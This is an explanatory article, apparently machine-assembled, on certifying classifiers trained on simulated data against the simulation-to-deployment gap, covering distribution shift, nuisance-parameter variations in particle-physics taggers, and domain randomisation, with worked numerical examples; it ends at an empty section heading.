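# Certifying that classifiers trained on simulated data will work in deployment

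## What is the gap between simulation and deployment, and what would certify a classifier against it?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a pattern of energy deposits in a particle detector "electron" or "proton", or a message "harmful" or "harmless". Developers train it on labelled examples and then measure how often it errs on other labelled examples from the same source, which is often a simulator or a collection that somebody selected and labelled for the purpose. But the people who rely on the classifier care about its error on the data it receives in deployment. Those data usually arrive without labels and differ from the training data in ways the developers only partly know. Certifying the classifier means establishing, by proof or measurement, that its error in deployment stays below a stated limit.

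### Reasons for training on simulation

The main attraction of a simulator is that every event it produces has a known label. A physicist who wants to tell electrons from protons has no formula for the probability of a given pattern of deposits, and recorded particles are unlabelled. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe the usual solution, which is to run the simulator for electrons and again for protons, store each event's sensor readings with a label for how it was generated, and train a neural network on the pairs.

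Another reason is that collider experiments look for phenomena so rare that ATLAS and CMS, two large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, keep only about one collision in 100,000 for analysis, according to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (Carleo, Cirac and colleagues, 2019). Some searches are for hypothetical particles that may not exist, and there are no recorded examples of those.

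Robotics researchers use simulation because collecting real data is expensive and can be dangerous. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that hardware prices and the need for human attendants limit how much real data a laboratory can collect, whereas a modern simulator runs thousands of robots at once with no risk of injury.

Curated real data raise the same difficulty as simulated data. For example, astronomers estimate the redshifts of galaxies from coarse colour measurements, using models trained on galaxies that also have precise spectra. The galaxies with spectra are a selected group, and Carleo and colleagues note the concern that they may not represent the rest. This is a regression task, but the same problem applies to classification.

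### How the gap arises

*Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (Dorigo and de Castro Manzano, 2020) lists the ways a simulated collision can differ from a real one. The calculation of the collision is approximate. The detector's calibration constants have errors, as do physical quantities such as the mass of a decaying particle, and some regions of the input space contain few simulated events. For example, if a calibration error makes the real detector register every energy 1% higher than the simulated detector does, each real electron and proton lands at a slightly different point in the input space from its simulated counterpart, so a boundary fitted to the simulated events is in the wrong place for the real ones.

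Simulation platforms built for speed, such as Gazebo Classic and early versions of MuJoCo, treat a robot's camera as an ideal pinhole, so their images lack lens flare, the coloured fringes of chromatic aberration and the skew that a rolling shutter produces when the scene moves. Aljalbout and colleagues report that features learned from such images transfer poorly to real ones. They describe a similar mismatch in depth sensors. Many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed variance, but a real sensor's uncertainty depends on distance, and its readings go missing at the edges of objects.

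The same survey distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a given system does in each. It argues that a simulator cannot replicate the world exactly and does not need to for transfer to succeed. For a classifier, an obvious difference between simulated and real images may therefore be harmless if the output does not depend on it, while a barely visible difference may do a lot of harm.

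Duarte and colleagues also point out that training on an imperfect simulation makes a classifier worse than it could have been, but doesn't by itself introduce a mistake into a physics result. The mistake comes from also measuring the classifier's performance on the imperfect simulation and assuming that the figure holds for real data. Certification is therefore mostly about measuring performance correctly, since a poorly trained classifier is still usable if its error rate is correctly known.

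### Notation and measures of performance

Let x be an input and y its true label. A simulator with settings v produces pairs from a joint distribution p(x, y | v). The settings that matter here are nuisance parameters, which are uncertain quantities, such as a detector's energy scale, that affect the data but are not of interest in themselves. Developers normally train on the *nominal simulation*, p(x, y | v₀), where v₀ is the best estimate of these parameters. The *deployment distribution* Q is the joint distribution of inputs and true labels where the classifier is used.

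The *error rate* of a classifier f on Q, written err_Q(f), is the share of inputs from Q that f assigns to the wrong class. Most classifiers compute a score and assign an input to the positive class, the class of interest, if its score is above the *decision threshold*. Physicists call the positive class signal and the negative class background. The *efficiency*, or true positive rate, is the share of truly positive inputs that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative inputs that do. The *ROC curve*, short for receiver operating characteristic, plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The *AUC*, the area under that curve, equals the chance that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

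A toy model by Dorigo and de Castro Manzano shows how a nuisance parameter affects these quantities. Scores run from 0 to 1. The density of signal scores rises exponentially, and the density of background scores falls exponentially at a rate α, the nuisance parameter. Suppose an analyst believes that α is 1.5 and wants to let through 10% of the background. The threshold is then about 0.80. If α is really 1.0, the same threshold lets through 12.8% of the background, and if α is 2.0, it lets through 7.7%. The efficiency is 28.6% in all three cases because α does not affect the signal. In a search for a small excess over the expected background, 28% more background than expected could be mistaken for a discovery.

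### Types of shift, with a one-feature example

An even simpler case, with two equally common classes and a single number as input, allows exact calculation. Negative inputs follow N(−1, 1), the normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and positive inputs follow N(+1, 1). The classifier labels an input positive when it exceeds a threshold of 0, which is the best possible rule. It misclassifies each class with probability 15.9%, so its overall error rate is 15.9%.

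Now suppose the instrument in deployment adds 0.5 to every input while the threshold stays the same. The classifier then misses 6.7% of the positives, fewer than before, but accepts 30.9% of the negatives, and the error rate rises to 18.8%. The AUC stays at 0.92 because adding the same offset to all inputs doesn't change their ranking, so comparing AUC values alone would not reveal the problem. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would restore the original error rate, but that requires knowing about the offset.

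Machine-learning researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the example, an input at x is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). If this relation holds in deployment, 0 remains the best threshold for any distribution of inputs, but the error rate can still change considerably. The classifier errs on 12% of inputs at distance 1 from the threshold and 38% of those at distance 0.25, so it has a higher error rate in a deployment full of borderline cases than it had in simulation.

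A *change in class shares* (label shift or prior probability shift in much of the literature) alters how common each class is but not the distribution of inputs within each class. Particle physicists constantly face this shift because they often train on equal numbers of signal and background events, as Duarte and colleagues describe, although real signal may be very scarce or absent. The ROC curve does not depend on the shares, but the fraction of positive verdicts that are correct does. In the one-feature example, 84% of the inputs above the threshold are truly positive when the classes are equally common. When only one input in ten is positive, that figure falls to 37%, although the error rate remains 15.9%. If the old and new shares are known, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probabilities.

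The remaining type is a *change in the label given the input*, or concept shift, in which the same x now goes with a different y. How common it is depends on the field. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that shifts in the inputs prevail in computer vision because people label the same picture consistently, whereas tables, such as those of incomes, often lack variables that influence the label, so the relation between the recorded columns and the label varies from place to place.

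These categories are not mutually exclusive. A change in class shares also alters the probability of a label given the input, by Bayes' theorem. When two classes never overlap, a change in their shares also meets the definition of covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) shows this with a pair of uniform distributions. Duarte and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any mismatch between training and production data, but here it always has the narrow sense.

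González and colleagues give a damaged sensor or a change of lighting as an example of covariate shift, which assumes that the relation between reading and label stays the same. In the one-feature example, the offset of 0.5 changes that relation. A reading of 0.25 meant a 62% chance of a positive before the offset and means a 38% chance after it. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that moving all inputs in one direction can produce concept shift. A method that assumes covariate shift would therefore be the wrong remedy for a sensor miscalibrated in this way.

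For certification, it matters at least as much whether the simulator has a setting that reproduces the difference. An energy scale that is off by one per cent is a nuisance parameter at the wrong value, so p(x, y | v) matches the real data for some v. An *unmodelled shift* is a difference that no varied setting represents. Aljalbout and colleagues make this distinction for robots. Simulators include friction and mass as parameters, whose values may be wrong, but typically leave out wear and heating. Measurements on the real robot can correct a wrong parameter, but if the simulator treats a flexible body as rigid, tuning its parameters may not help. In the one-feature example, suppose the simulator has a setting for the offset but none for the noise. If the standard deviation of both classes grows from 1 to 1.5 in deployment, the error rate rises to 25.2%, and no choice of offset reproduces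 the data.

### The form of a certificate

A certificate for a classifier f names an uncertainty set U, which is a collection of possible deployment distributions, together with an error limit ε and a small number δ. It then takes this form:

With confidence 1 − δ, err_Q(f) ≤ ε for every Q in U.

The confidence refers to the random sample used to compute the limit, not to the probability that the classifier will work. If one drew many such samples and computed a limit from each, at most a fraction δ of the limits would be false.

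Such a statement supports a conclusion about deployment only if we also know that the bound holds on U and that the actual deployment distribution lies in U. In the one-feature example, let U contain every offset b between −0.5 and +0.5. The error rate at offset b is ½[Φ(−1 − b) + Φ(−1 + b)], where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This expression grows as b moves away from zero in either direction, so the error rate is at most 18.8% across U, and δ is zero because no sampling took place. Whether the real instrument's offset lies between −0.5 and +0.5 depends on the instrument and can't be derived from this formula. If the offset is actually 1, the error rate is 26.1%, and the bound on U, though still true, doesn't apply.

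When physicists vary nuisance parameters, they are in effect claiming that the true distribution belongs to U. Duarte and colleagues write that one parametrises the perturbations in the hope that the resulting family is "flexible enough to encompass the true data distribution". Enlarging U makes membership more plausible but worsens the limit. Allowing offsets up to 1 raises ε to 26.1%, and allowing offsets of any size raises it to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. With no restriction on U, the limit is worse still. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) considers a deployment in which the probabilities of the two labels are exchanged for every input, and there the example classifier would err 84.1% of the time. Some restriction on U is therefore unavoidable, and *Failing Loudly* (2018) likewise treats it as settled that correcting for a shift requires assumptions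 about it.

Evidence that the bound holds on U varies in strength. A proof, like the calculation for offsets above, covers every member of U with certainty if its premises are true. A statistical guarantee comes from a random sample and holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the example classifier errs on 15.9% of 10,000 fresh simulated events, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean) limits its true error on the nominal simulation to 17.1% with 95% confidence. Here U contains only the nominal distribution, and ten million more simulated events would tighten the 17.1% limit without extending the guarantee to any other distribution. An empirical stress test measures the error at a chosen list of variations, and the range of the results is the variation envelope that physicists commonly quote. Extending those results to distributions between or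 beyond the listed variations requires a further argument.

None of this evidence helps establish membership, which requires knowledge of the instrument or data from deployment. Unlabelled data are of limited help because, under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), they cannot by themselves distinguish covariate shift from a change in class shares. Suppose that the deployment inputs in the one-feature example have the distribution they would have if one in ten were positive. If the class shares have changed, an input at x = 1 is positive with probability 45%. Covariate shift could produce the same distribution of inputs, but the probability would remain 88%.

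## What does testing over a range of simulated variations show?

Developers can test how much a nuisance parameter affects a trained classifier by changing the parameter's value in the simulator, simulating new events and measuring the classifier's performance on them. The classifier stays fixed, unlike in methods that train on the varied samples. Particle physicists do this routinely and report the resulting changes as systematic uncertainties. These uncertainties come from imperfect knowledge of the simulator or instrument, and simulating more events doesn't reduce them.

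### The procedure on a fixed classifier

The ATLAS Collaboration describes a full example in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024). A jet is the spray of particles that a quark or gluon produces in the detector, and a tagger is a classifier that infers what kind of particle started the jet. ATLAS trained six taggers on the nominal simulation to distinguish jets started by energetic top quarks from the much more common jets started by light quarks and gluons. ATLAS then ran all six on the nominal test set and on altered copies of it.

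The work starts with a list of nuisance parameters. A tracking detector records the paths of charged particles, and a calorimeter measures energy in clusters of cells. For the tracks, ATLAS varied the rate of spurious tracks, the share of real tracks that the software finds, and a possible bias in the tracks' measured momentum. For the clusters, it varied the energy scale, energy resolution, and position resolution.

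Calibration measurements set the ranges for these variations. To calibrate the energy scale, physicists select isolated particles and divide the energy E measured by the calorimeter by the momentum p measured by the tracker. The small difference in average E/p between recorded and simulated particles is the uncertainty on the energy scale, and the difference in the spread of E/p gives the uncertainty on the resolution.

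The usual next step is to shift each setting up and down by one standard deviation of its uncertainty while keeping the others at their nominal values. For the energy scale, ATLAS shifted the cluster energies both ways and kept the larger of the two changes in background rejection (the reciprocal of the false positive rate), measured at the threshold that accepts 50% of top jets.

Some settings are easy to vary in only one direction. For example, deleting tracks from a simulated event or adding noise to an energy is easy, but doing the reverse is hard. In those cases, ATLAS assumed that the opposite shift would have an equal and opposite effect. In *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, a thesis that includes this study, Greif (2026) points out that the symmetric band therefore allows for taggers performing better on recorded data than in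 simulation, which nobody expects of a tagger trained on simulation.

Once the altered datasets exist, testing another tagger only requires running it on them. The method needs no labelled data from deployment, so it works for hypothetical particles that nobody has recorded. But its results depend on the list of variations being complete. ATLAS assumed, for example, that errors in splitting and merging clusters were negligible, and it warned that the totals were rough estimates, unfit for a physics analysis. Greif reports one check against recorded collisions. For the tagger that uses 15 hand-designed quantities, the total uncertainty covered the measured discrepancy between data and simulation at every jet momentum. This is encouraging, but that tagger uses much less of the fine detail in a jet than the best taggers do, so the result may not hold for them.

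### Quadrature sums and envelopes

The developers now have a list of changes, one for each setting, and need a single figure. Let g be the performance measure and Δᵢ the change in g when setting i alone moves by one standard deviation. If g is nearly linear in the settings over these ranges, the effect of moving several settings is the sum of their separate effects. If the errors in the settings are also independent, the variances of those effects add. The standard deviation of g is then

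√(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₖ²).

Changes of 3% and 4% combine in quadrature to 5%, because it is unlikely that both settings are off by a full standard deviation in the harmful direction.

Physicists quote the envelope, the range from the lowest result to the highest, when the variations are alternative answers to the same question and have no assigned probabilities. If two alternatives raise the result by 3% and 4%, the envelope extends to 4%. Adding them in quadrature would give 5%, which counts the same uncertainty twice, and each additional near-identical alternative would increase the total.

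The ATLAS Collaboration uses both rules in *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025). Its simulation of how quarks and gluons radiate contains two energy scales that the theory doesn't fix. ATLAS multiplied each by 0.5, 1 or 2, left out the two combinations that move the scales to opposite extremes, and took the envelope of the seven results. It then added this envelope in quadrature to the uncertainties from other sources, which treats the envelope's width as a standard deviation. The factor of two is a convention that no calibration measurement supports, so the total has no exact confidence level, though physicists usually read it as one standard deviation.

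### Joint effects

Adding effects in quadrature assumes that the error rate responds linearly to each shift, and the one-feature example shows how badly that assumption can fail. Suppose the offset in that example is the sum of two contributions, one from the sensor and one from its amplifier, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Shifting either one alone by 0.5 raises the error rate from 15.9% to 18.8%, an increase of 2.9 points. Adding the two increases in quadrature gives 4.1 points. But if both contributions are +0.5, the offset is 1 and the error rate is 26.1%, an increase of 10.3 points. The error curve is flat at the nominal setting and steepens away from it, so the second shift raises the error rate much more than the first. Two full shifts in the same direction are less likely than one, but even at one standard deviation of the total offset, 0.71, the error rate rises by 5.6 points,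 which is still more than the quadrature estimate.

Romero, Cranmer and Whiteson (2025) stress in *Efficient Estimation of Unfactorizable Systematic Uncertainties* that two nuisance parameters can be statistically independent while their effects on an efficiency are not. In their example from collider physics, each simulated event contains three jets. One parameter scales the energy of the leading jet, and the other scales the energies of the remaining two. The efficiency is the share of selected events in which the jets' momenta nearly cancel perpendicular to the beam, leaving less than 50 GeV of apparent missing energy.

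A common shortcut is to measure the efficiency along each axis, with the other setting at its nominal value, and multiply the results to predict every combination. Romero and colleagues applied this shortcut using 49 settings on the two axes. It predicted the highest efficiency at the centre of the plane, whereas the real efficiency was high along a diagonal. Because of how missing energy is defined, changing only one scale unbalances the jets and makes energy appear to be missing, while changing both together preserves the balance. One-at-a-time testing leaves out the combinations where the errors compensate. The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, since the scales run from 0.5 to 1.5, far beyond a typical calibration error, and the efficiency comes from simple cuts, not a learned classifier.

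To fix this, Romero and colleagues propose fitting a smooth statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the efficiencies at a few settings, then simulating next wherever a new result would most reduce the model's uncertainty. With the same number of simulations, 49, the model's error was much smaller than the shortcut's. It also did better in a version with four energy scales, using 97 simulations. They checked that answer against a full grid of 25 values per scale, which has 390,625 points. The fitted model is still an estimate, and it could miss a narrow region of failure between the simulated settings.

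### Comparing two generators

Some of the largest differences between simulation and data don't correspond to a setting that physicists can vary. The program that simulates a collision, called an event generator, models the *parton shower*, in which quarks and gluons radiate more quarks and gluons, and *hadronisation*, in which these bind into the particles that reach the detector. Theorists cannot calculate either process exactly, and two widely used generators, Pythia and Herwig, model them differently. In a two-point variation, physicists run the classifier on events from each generator and take the difference in performance as an uncertainty.

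*Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2026) applies this test to GN2, a transformer that distinguishes jets containing a bottom quark (b-jets) from those containing a charm quark (c-jets) and from the rest (light-jets). Its training events came from the Powheg Box generator, with Pythia simulating the shower. The ATLAS Collaboration evaluated GN2 and its simpler predecessor, DL1d, on events in which Herwig replaced Pythia and on events in which Sherpa replaced both Powheg Box and Pythia. The table gives the share of jets accepted under each alternative, divided by the share accepted under the nominal simulation, at the threshold that accepts 70% of b-jets.

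| Jets | Herwig, DL1d | Herwig, GN2 | Sherpa, DL1d | Sherpa, GN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-jets | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| c-jets | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 0.938 |
| light-jets | 1.003 | 1.000 | 1.039 | 1.013 |

The acceptance of b-jets changes by less than 2%. The acceptance of c-jets, which the tagger should reject, changes by up to 10%, and that of light-jets by up to 4% at a looser threshold that accepts 85% of b-jets. ATLAS concludes that GN2's greater complexity does not make it more dependent on the generator. Most of the 12 comparisons over both thresholds support this, with GN2's ratio closer to 1 than DL1d's in seven and equal in two. The clearest exception is the c-jets under Herwig in the table, where GN2's acceptance falls by 9.6% and DL1d's by 4.9%.

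It is much harder to say what a 9.6% difference implies about real collisions. When physicists shift an energy scale by one standard deviation, they know from the calibration how probable a larger error is. They have no comparable information for the step from Pythia to Herwig. No continuous setting connects the two, no probability can be assigned to either being right, and the real process need not lie between them. Greif likewise writes that modelling uncertainties of this kind are "not true systematic uncertainties with a nuisance parameter that can be varied", and that whether to include them is often "a somewhat philosophical question".

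Two generators give only a very imprecise estimate of how much plausible simulators vary. If they were independent random draws from a normal population of such simulators and differed by d, the estimated standard deviation would be d/√2, and the 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from 0.45 to 32 times that estimate. Generators are also not independent. Their developers share theoretical approximations and tune the generators to overlapping data, so two generators can agree closely and both be wrong.

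A two-point variation can also change several parts of the simulation at once. Switching from Pythia to Herwig, for example, changes both the shower and the hadronisation model. The ATLAS top-tagging study separated these two effects for background jets by comparing two Herwig samples that differed only in the shower and two Sherpa samples that differed only in hadronisation. Such comparisons identify the source of a difference, but they do not assign a probability to it.

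These uncertainties can be large and can depend heavily on the choice of generators. One example is the ATLAS quark/gluon tagger, a transformer that separates jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. ATLAS measured the tagger's scale factors (its efficiency in recorded data divided by its efficiency in simulation) with methods that rely partly on simulation. The total uncertainty on these ratios is 10% to 70% for quark jets and 10% to 95% for gluon jets, depending on the jet's momentum and direction. These totals include uncertainties from detector calibration and the measurement method as well as from theory. For jets near the centre of the detector with momenta between about 100 and 500 GeV, the shower model contributes the most uncertainty.

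For the data from 2015 to 2018, *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* compares shower models by taking an envelope over samples from Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa. All of these samples use string hadronisation, in which particles form as stretched strings of colour field break. The string model in the Herwig sample had not been adjusted to data, and ATLAS calls the resulting estimate conservative. For quark jets near the centre, this sample disagrees with all the others, so leaving it out could shrink the uncertainty considerably without any new evidence about real jets. For the 2024 data, ATLAS used newly available samples and took the difference between two Herwig showers, so the shower uncertainties for the two periods are different quantities. The hadronisation uncertainty for both periods is the difference between two Sherpa samples, one with strings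 and one in which particles form from clusters.

### Accuracy and resilience

Developers can also use generator comparisons to choose between classifiers, and a less accurate classifier may be preferable. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, trained many taggers of different designs and sizes on Pythia jets, for both quark/gluon and top tagging. They recorded each tagger's AUC on Pythia jets and the percentage by which the AUC changed on Herwig jets. A tagger is *resilient* if this change is small. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the taggers that no other tagger beats on both AUC and resilience.

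Along this frontier, more accurate classifiers are less resilient. The Particle Transformer, the most complex design in the study, reached the highest AUC but depended more on the generator than simple designs did. Training small networks to imitate a larger one improved many of them, but none got past the frontier. The ATLAS top-tagging study found a similar trade-off with a full detector simulation, which Gambhir and colleagues did not use. Its most accurate tagger, ParticleNet, let through one background jet in 156 and had the largest uncertainty. The tagger with the smallest uncertainty, a network whose design limits the influence of low-momentum particles, let through one in 24. A plausible explanation is that the most useful details for telling jets apart include those that generators model worst.

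Gambhir and colleagues tested how this affects a measurement by using two networks on the frontier to estimate the share of quark jets in a mixed sample. Both networks had learned from Pythia jets and gave roughly correct answers on them. On Herwig jets with a true share of 50%, the large network's estimate was 29.6% and the small one's was 33.6%. The researchers then corrected both estimates with another network that reweights jets from one generator to resemble those from the other. The large network's estimate became 52.9% ± 0.6% and the small one's became 47.8% ± 1.7%, and the researchers class only the large network as biased. At this share, though, the remaining errors are similar in size (2.9 and 2.2 points), and the classifications differ mainly because the small network's error bar is wider. The case for the small network is stronger at a true share of 25%, where its corrected estimate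 is off by 1.8 points and the large network's by 5.5.

GN2 seems to be an exception to the trade-off, since it is far more accurate than DL1d and mostly no more sensitive to the generator. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* describes the agreement between simulation and recorded collisions as similar for the two taggers, but Greif, looking at successive generations of ATLAS taggers, concludes that the gap has grown with the move to transformers. Both could be right if the more expressive networks exploit details that all the generators get wrong in the same way, because comparing generators cannot reveal an error they share.

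### Random sampling of settings

Random sampling allows a statement about settings that nobody tested. Suppose the developers choose a probability distribution over all the nuisance parameters together, draw n settings from it independently, and test the classifier at each. Let q be the probability that a setting drawn in this way makes the classifier fail, for instance by pushing its error rate above a stated limit. The probability that all n draws pass is

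(1 − q)ⁿ.

For n = 300 and q = 1%, this is 4.9%. If more than 1% of settings failed, a clean run of 300 would therefore have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit:

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 independently drawn settings all pass, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of settings fail, weighted by the sampling distribution. If one of the 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a failure.

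This calculation does not depend on the number of nuisance parameters. With 20 parameters, a grid of five values for each would need about 95 trillion simulations, but 300 random draws give the same 1% limit as they would for one parameter. Each draw varies all the parameters at once, so the limit also covers their joint effects. The draws must be independent, which rules out the adaptive sampling of Romero and colleagues, and the developers must not have tuned the classifier on them. Each pass also relies on an estimated error rate. At an error rate near 19%, a test on 10,000 events has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a setting with a true error rate just above the allowed maximum can pass by luck unless the developers set the pass mark somewhat lower.

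The 1% does not bound the worst case. In the one-feature example, suppose the error limit is 22.1%, which the classifier reaches at an offset of 0.75 in either direction. If the developers draw offsets from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, only 0.27% of settings exceed the limit, and there is a 44% chance that 300 draws include none of them. Yet at an offset of 1.5, which is possible but extremely improbable under this distribution, the error rate is 34.9%.

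The choice of distribution matters just as much. If the offsets are instead spread evenly between −1 and +1, 25% of settings exceed the same limit, with the same classifier and simulator. A 1% limit is informative about the real instrument when calibration data support the sampling distribution, but it describes only the sampled range if the developers chose that range for convenience.

### Differences that nobody varied

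None of these tests covers an unmodelled shift. If the developers in the one-feature example vary only the offset, from −0.5 to +0.5, the error rate ranges from 15.9% to 18.8%. Whether they tested every offset in that range or drew 300 at random, they would see an error rate above 18.8% only through statistical fluctuation. But increasing the noise from 1 to 1.5 raises the error rate to 25.2%, even with no offset. That increase of 9.4 points is more than three times the 2.9-point range found by varying the offset.

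Developers who suspect that their list is incomplete sometimes widen the ranges as a precaution. Here, an offset range of about ±0.95 would raise the top of the envelope to 25.2%. But the match would be a coincidence, because the range of an offset is unrelated to the amount of noise. With a noise of 2, the error rate would be 30.9%, above the widened envelope.

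## Does training on randomised simulations help in deployment?

Developers can vary the simulator's settings when training a classifier as well as when testing it. In domain randomisation, they draw the settings at random from a chosen range and train on the resulting mixture of simulations. They hope that a classifier that works across many versions of the simulator will also work on real data. This can reduce the error in deployment considerably, but it does not by itself guarantee a low error. Training minimises the average error over simulated settings, and the error on the real instrument may be far above that average.

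### The algorithm and its objective

The developers start by choosing a probability distribution p(v) over the simulator's settings. For each training example, they draw settings v from p(v), simulate an input x and its label y, discard v, and adjust the classifier f to reduce its loss ℓ(f(x), y). The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions that serves as a smooth substitute for the error rate. Over many examples, this procedure minimises

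E_{v∼p(v)} E_{(x,y)∼p(x,y|v)} [ℓ(f(x), y)],

which is the average loss at each setting, averaged again over the settings.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formulates the objective similarly, separating the scene properties that matter for the task, such as an object's pose, from those that don't, such as its texture. If the label is independent of the irrelevant properties, minimising the average loss encourages the network to ignore them. Developers therefore have to know which properties are irrelevant. For example, someone training a classifier to recognise ripe fruit should not randomise the fruit's colour.

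### Locating real objects after training on unrealistic images

The standard reference for training on randomised simulations comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used only simulated images to train networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". The task is regression, since the output is a position, but a classifier trained on simulated images faces the same gap between simulated and real images.

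Every surface in a simulated scene, including the robot and the floor, received a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern, with no attempt at realism. The number and position of the lights varied, as did the camera's position, angle and field of view. Up to ten other objects lay on the table as distractors. The target's colour was random too, so the networks could recognise it only by its shape and size.

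Tobin and colleagues tested on 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric objects, some with distractors and some with the target partly hidden. The average error of about 1.5 cm was small enough for a robot to pick up the target in 38 of 40 attempts in cluttered scenes.

The researchers also removed parts of the randomisation to see which ones mattered. Training without distractors raised the error on real scenes with distractors from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Keeping the simulated camera fixed raised the error for an object alone on the table from 1.3 cm to 2.0 cm. Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures, but adding random noise to the images made almost no difference. The benefit therefore depended on what was randomised, and the researchers found out which parts mattered by testing on real images.

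For certification, the most important figure is the error on simulated images, which was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Anyone relying on it would have underestimated the real error by a factor of three or more, even though the simulated images varied far more than real ones do. The evidence that the networks work comes from the photographs and the robot trials. If the 40 attempts were a random sample of the robot's future work, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 15%. But all the photographs came from one fixed camera, so they are little evidence of how well the networks would work in other rooms or with other cameras.

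### Smearing and the two-feature example

Physicists call the same procedure *smearing*. As Duarte and colleagues describe it, one simulates events at several values of a nuisance parameter and then discards the information about which value produced which event. The training data then follow the mixture

p(x, y) = ∫ p(x, y | v) p(v) dv,

and the rest is ordinary supervised learning.

An example with two features shows what this does to a classifier. Let a and b be independent measurements, each following N(−1, 1) for negatives and N(+1, 1) for positives, with equally common classes. In deployment, b may carry an unknown offset. The nominal simulation has no offset, so the best classifier for it labels an input positive when a + b exceeds 0. This classifier mislabels 7.9% of inputs without an offset and 25.1% with an offset of 2.

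Now suppose the developers add a random offset to b in every training example, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Within each class, b then has variance 1 + s² and a still has variance 1. The log-odds that an input is positive become

2a + 2b/(1 + s²),

so the best classifier for the mixture gives b a weight of 1/(1 + s²) relative to a. With s = 2, the weight is one fifth. The error without an offset rises to 12.0%, and the error with an offset of 2 falls to 13.7%. The table gives results for other values of s, for a larger offset, and for an offset on a, which the developers did not randomise.

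| Training offsets on b (s) | Relative weight of b | No offset | Offset 2 on b | Offset 6 on b | Offset 2 on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 1 | 7.9% | 25.1% | 49.9% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 9.0% | 17.0% | 45.5% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 12.0% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 1/17 | 14.5% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 41.4% |
| b left out | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 42.1% |

Randomisation makes the classifier rely less on b and more on a, which helps if the real offset is large and hurts if it is small. With s = 2, the randomised classifier is better than the nominal one only for offsets above about 0.95, and 37% of the training offsets are smaller than that. For offsets above about 3, a classifier that leaves out b would be better than either.

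The last column shows that if the offset affects a, the randomised classifier errs on 39.2% of inputs and the nominal one on 25.1%. Training against a known weakness in one feature made the classifier rely more on another feature, and nobody checked whether that one was sound. Gaining robustness to the varied settings may therefore reduce robustness to an unmodelled shift.

Duarte and colleagues list several shortcomings of smearing, which the example illustrates. The classifier's output still depends on the nuisance parameter, so physicists must work out how uncertainty in that parameter affects their results. With s = 2, an offset of 2 moves the score a third of the way from the average positive to the threshold. Invariance training gives developers direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and insensitivity, but with smearing they can only widen or narrow p(v). Smearing can also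 perform much worse than a parameterised classifier, which takes the nuisance parameter as an extra input. A classifier given the offset could subtract it from b and err on 7.9% of inputs, whatever the offset.

### What an average guarantees

For s = 2, the randomised classifier's error averaged over the training offsets is 13.7%, compared with 20.7% for the nominal classifier. No other classifier that classifies each input separately has a lower average. If p(v) accurately describes what the developers know about the instrument, this is a good reason to prefer the randomised classifier. But in training each event has its own offset, whereas a real instrument may have the same offset for every event. If that offset is 6, the error is 25.5% on all the instrument's data.

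The average error weakly limits how many settings can be bad. If the average over p(v) is 1%, at most a tenth of the settings, weighted by p(v), can have an error of 10% or more, because otherwise those settings alone would push the average above 1%. The average doesn't show which settings these are. In the terms used for certificates, a test on fresh randomised data covers an uncertainty set containing only the mixture distribution, not the individual settings that make it up.

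Developers can instead train to protect against the worst setting. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2022) analyses a robot-control method that minimises the largest shortfall over all simulators, where the shortfall is how much worse a policy performs than the best policy for that simulator. In the two-feature example, minimising the largest shortfall over offsets of up to 6 in either direction reduces b's weight to about 3% of a's (among classifiers that compare a weighted sum with 0). The error is then at most 15.5% across that range, but with no offset it is 15.2%, almost twice the nominal classifier's.

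### Bounds for control policies

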